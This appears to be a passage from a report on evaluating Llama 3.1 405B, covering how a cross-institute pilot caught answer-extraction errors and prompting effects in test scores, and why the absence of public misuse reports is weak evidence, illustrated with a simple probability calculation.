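| Institute | First mathematics score | Corrected score | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | No change reported | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | No change reported | 82.7 |

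When the institutes compared their code and the model's answers, they traced the difference in mathematics results to how the software picked out the final answer from the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. Singapore's error rate was 10.1% at first and 3.8% after correction, so more than 60% of the model's apparent mistakes came from the test setup.

If Singapore had tested the model alone, it might have had no reason to question a plausible score of 89.9%. The teams noticed the problem because of the other two scores, and found the cause by sharing transcripts. A similar error in a test of dangerous abilities would make a model look safer than it is.

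The reading scores differed for another reason, the way each institute prompted the model. The US institute spent more time on its prompt, gave more specific instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. The model scored 9.4 points higher in the US test than in the UK's, though neither institute had made a mistake. Prompting can therefore affect scores a good deal, even in a simple reading test.

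The pilot shows that competent teams can make such errors even on an easy, familiar test, and that a second laboratory can catch them. It does not show that Meta made comparable errors. The institutes also discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. Both practices would have made Meta's studies with people easier to interpret.

### Evidence of misuse

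None of these tests examined real attacks, so they cannot show whether anyone has used the 405B model to cause serious harm. Wan and colleagues cite a Microsoft report from 2024, before the model's release, that attackers may already have been using language models for reconnaissance and to find vulnerabilities, but this does not connect any attack to Llama 3.1 405B.

Even finding no public reports of misuse would be weak evidence that nobody had misused the model. Meta has no records of what people do with private copies. A phishing victim sees the message but not the software used to write it. An attacker may also use a modified version under another name, so investigators who recover it might not recognise it as Llama.

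Some evidence may never become public. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that, for biological weapons, key evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face remains confidential to prevent misuse.

How much silence should reassure people depends on how likely misuse would be to come to light. Suppose someone initially puts the chance of serious misuse at 20%. If investigators would publicly trace such a case 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 5%:

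0.20 × 0.20 ÷ (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80) ≈ 5%

If they would trace it only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but private copies are probably closer to the second case than the first.

Even a confirmed attack using the 405B model would count against Meta's finding on uplift only if investigators had evidence that the model made the attack possible, or at least substantially faster or more effective. The attacker might have succeeded just as easily with a search engine or another chatbot.
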